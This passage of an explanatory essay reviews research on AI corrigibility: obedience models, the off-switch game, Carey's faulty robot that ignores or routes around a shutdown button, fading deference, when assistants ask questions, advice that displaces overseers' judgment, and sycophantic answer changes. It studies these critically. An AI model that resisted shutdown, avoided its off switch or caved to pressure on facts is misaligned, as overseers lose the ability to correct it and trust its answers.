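| Re, how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the criterion | How much of an action's value the robot's features capture | 1 |
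| C, valid knowledge that the weighted sum misses | Good reasons for an order that the robot's features leave out | None left to miss |

In the lens model equation, the model's advantage is its gain from consistency minus the knowledge it loses. When Re is 1, the loss is zero, and when G is also 1, the whole advantage is 1 − Rs. The obedience model's assumptions guarantee the robot's advantage by ruling out everything else that could go wrong. Goldberg's models had no such guarantee, partly because the clinicians they copied gave some test scores the wrong weight. The obedience model excludes such errors by assuming that whatever people tend to order is what they want.

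The autonomy advantage also accounts for how many points each mistake loses, while correlations don't. When one action is worth 3 points more than the other, the person orders the worse one only 5% of the time. The advantage is then 0.14, about half its value for a gap of 1 point, even though each mistake loses three times as many points.

### When the robot's model leaves something out

A robot might assume that users care only about length, and that an answer's value rises or falls steadily with it. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, the robot will always choose the short or the long one, even if the user keeps ordering the medium one, because no weight on length makes the medium one best. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best.

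In simulations by Milli and colleagues, people cared about ten features. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Each extra feature is another possible reason for an order. If an assistant tracks only length, Ben's order for a long answer to someone in mourning looks like a slip. If it also tracks the topic, the user's mood and the time of day, any of these might explain the order, so the assistant has more reason to follow it. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

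Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the weights. One simple method picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A robot using this method obeys the first order whenever any weights could justify it, and acts the same way whatever β it assumes. The theoretically best method combines the orders with the robot's prior expectations, which makes it more sensitive to mistakes about the person. If the robot wrongly assumes that the person gives orders almost at random, its prior expectations can outweigh all of the person's orders.

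Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders (ten in their simulations) and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed on the evidence of that order alone. It should nearly always find that it would have. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

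The check can fail if the robot's model has a different fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose model treats two different actions as the same. The person always orders the better action, and the robot always performs the worse one. The model still predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the check and keeps performing the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

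### Why uncertainty makes a robot defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier model of why a robot might let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action that could help or harm the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will allow the action only when it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot considers both help and harm possible.

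With a fallible person, the result depends on who is more likely to be wrong. Let p be the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting is then worth 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p − e), so waiting is better than acting when

e < 1 − p

If p is 60%, the robot should wait for anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but if p is 95%, it should wait only for someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain has a reason to wait only for a person who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only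 if the robot is uncertain, and warns against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

### When the robot's estimate is wrong

The robot calculates p itself, so a faulty model can remove its reason to defer. In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to read the −50 as 54.

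The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It is uncertain about the person's preferences, but the risky action is better under every preference it considers possible, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of games the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the average is negative however well the person gives orders.

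Carey then lets the person order a shutdown after the robot has started the risky action but before it does any harm. The table shows how several designs perform.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Person's best average result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores it | Negative |
| Separate code forces the robot to shut down | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same code, but the robot can take a route that avoids the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
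| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot without the fault | 0 |
| Shutting down is worth as much to the robot as continuing, and avoiding the button costs it a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| Shutting down is worth as much to the robot as continuing, and avoiding the button gains it a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from ordering the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound robot obeys the first order and scores 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action but shuts down in time and scores 0.

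Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify, and should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot's disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey does. The two results are compatible. Disobedience helps when the robot's model is right, but people need an off switch most when the model is wrong. The favorable theorems don't cover that case.

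In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a goal in its own right. The system has five separate objectives, and performing the task can never outweigh deference, keeping the off switch available or telling the truth. Such a system doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want in order to defer to them, though its designers still have to specify deference correctly.

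### How deference fades

Deference can also disappear without a programming error. In the off-switch game, the robot gains less from waiting for a human's decision as it becomes more certain of what the human wants. The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* ends up following only the orders it would have chosen anyway. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that expects to learn more may even have a reason to avoid being shut down, so that it can keep observing people and later act on its conclusions.

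If the robot has learned the person's preferences correctly, its independence does no harm. But Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the person's choices alone can't establish whether it has. A robot that has learned the wrong preferences will interpret the person's objections as more mistakes.

A change of mind causes the same problem. Suppose Ana gives an assistant five orders a week about whether answers should open with praise. For six weeks she asks for praise, and for the next two she asks for none. If the assistant assumes that her preference is fixed and that each order is right 73% of the time, each order multiplies the odds in favor of what it requests by about 2.7. After 30 orders for praise and 10 against, the assistant puts the odds that she wants praise at about 485 million to 1. She would have to repeat her new instruction for another four weeks to bring the odds back to even.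 An assistant that allowed for changing preferences would give more weight to her recent orders, and it could also ask her what she wants.

### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant should ask when the question is likely to save more than it costs:

(p − e) × L > c

In this formula, p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, e is the chance that it will still be wrong after asking, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking the question.

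Suppose an overseer tells an assistant to delete "the old drafts", and two folders fit the description. The assistant is 95% sure which one the overseer means, so p, the chance that it guesses wrong, is 5%. Deleting the wrong folder would destroy three hours of work. Answering a question would take the overseer one minute, and there is a 2% chance that a hasty answer would still point to the wrong folder. Asking would save (0.05 − 0.02) × 180, or 5.4 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes, so the assistant should ask. If a wrong guess took only ten minutes to fix, asking would save just 0.3 minutes, and the assistant shouldn't ask.

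When questions are free, this rule is the same as the one for waiting in the off-switch game: the assistant should ask if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three assumptions behind the favorable results about deference: free feedback, a rational person, and a game played only once. It shows that minor changes to these assumptions can produce robots that resist correction.

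The rule has two weaknesses. It leaves out the later benefits of asking, even though one answer can settle many similar cases. More seriously, it depends on the assistant's own estimate of p, so an assistant that is wrongly certain will never ask. Developers could guard against this by requiring confirmation for whole categories of action, such as deleting files, however confident the assistant is.

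### Making a question informative

A question may also fail because the overseer doesn't understand why the assistant is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a game in which an AI system can act or ask, and a person can stop it only if it asks. The person knows what she values, and the AI system has information about the action that she can't see.

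In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. For an operator who worries about accidents, the grab is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and 430 if it is sound. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the operator worries about accidents. If she doesn't, she would want it to go ahead whether or not the bracket is damaged. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100.

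Since the robot knows about the damage, asking a question that would lead a worried operator to stop it would save 0.5 × 840, or 420 on average, far more than the 100 lost by asking. Asking would be worthwhile as long as the chance that she would want to stop the robot was above 100/840, or about 12%.

But the operator initially puts the chance that the bracket is damaged at only 30%. By her estimate, the grab has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, so she would let it go ahead. She would stop the robot only if she put the risk above about 34%. If a question doesn't change her estimate, asking only reduces the total value by 100, so the robot doesn't ask. It then carries out a grab that it has the information to recognize as dangerous.

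The problem disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, because the operator then knows to stop it when it asks. If the robot asked about every shelf, she would learn nothing from its questions. Tong also shows that a question the operator ignores can be worth asking if it makes her take the next one seriously. A chatbot can solve the problem more easily by explaining what it has found.

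### Advice that replaces the overseer's judgment

Explaining a problem leaves the decision with the overseer, but it can lead the overseer to copy the assistant's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans. The researchers chose datasets on which both people and AI models make many mistakes.

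Working without help, groups of three people gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help, and uses the model that provided the help to sort the questions.

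| Help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Divided questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. With Sonnet's help, the share of all questions on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another option was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove the help caused these changes.

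They also tried combining people's and models' answers, using the confidence of each to decide which answer to trust. Across 260 setups, the best method in each setup was still 0.3 points less accurate on average than either people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. They suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgment before giving them advice. A developer who records the overseer's answer first can also see whether the advice changed it.

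All of these questions had right answers. With matters of taste, it would be harder to tell whether advice had helped overseers see what they wanted or had replaced their preferences with the model's. In Wu's experiment, some workers defended responses they had rejected, which suggests that overseers might not notice the difference.

### Assistants that give way

Assistants can make the opposite mistake by abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. All six are well behind current models. When the user called each answer wrong and asserted the opposite, the models changed between 15.5% and 34% of their answers. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" and told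 them to reconsider, they changed 4% to 11%.

Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2% when users objected. Accuracy would fall by a similar amount if the models changed their answers equally often whether they were right or wrong. Users always took the opposite view, so they were wrong about 60% of the time and right about 40%. Changing a quarter of all answers at random would therefore lose 15 points and gain 10, for a net loss of 5. Jittham also reports that 19.4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would imply a fall of about 13 points instead of 6. Both sets of figures show harm, but they are inconsistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

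An assistant should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, because the objection is evidence. How much the objection should count depends on what the user is likely to know. For example, people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so a user's opinion on whether a review is fake is weak evidence. An assistant can follow an order without agreeing with it. If it concedes a factual point just to comply, the overseer loses information that might have led them to change the order.

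### The written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude. In a summary, *Claude's new constitution*, it says that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development, and should prioritize this even above ethics. Its reason, similar to Carey's, is that current models can make mistakes or cause harm because of mistaken beliefs.

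This rule doesn't require Claude to do whatever a user says. According to the constitution, as quoted in the news article *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree*, helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude can therefore tell an overseer that they seem mistaken, but it should not resist correction on that basis.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies on a chain of command. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says its models should follow the Spec and any relevant instructions from OpenAI, developers or users, even when not everyone would like the outcome. It also says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* instead pursues the person's good directly and treats orders only as evidence of what that good is.

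OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 18, 2026 update to the Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Correcting a false premise doesn't in itself override the user, who can still decide what to do with the corrected information.

But written rules don't guarantee behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. People may need to stop a model that fails to follow a rule about accepting correction, so Carey wanted an off switch that works without the model's cooperation.
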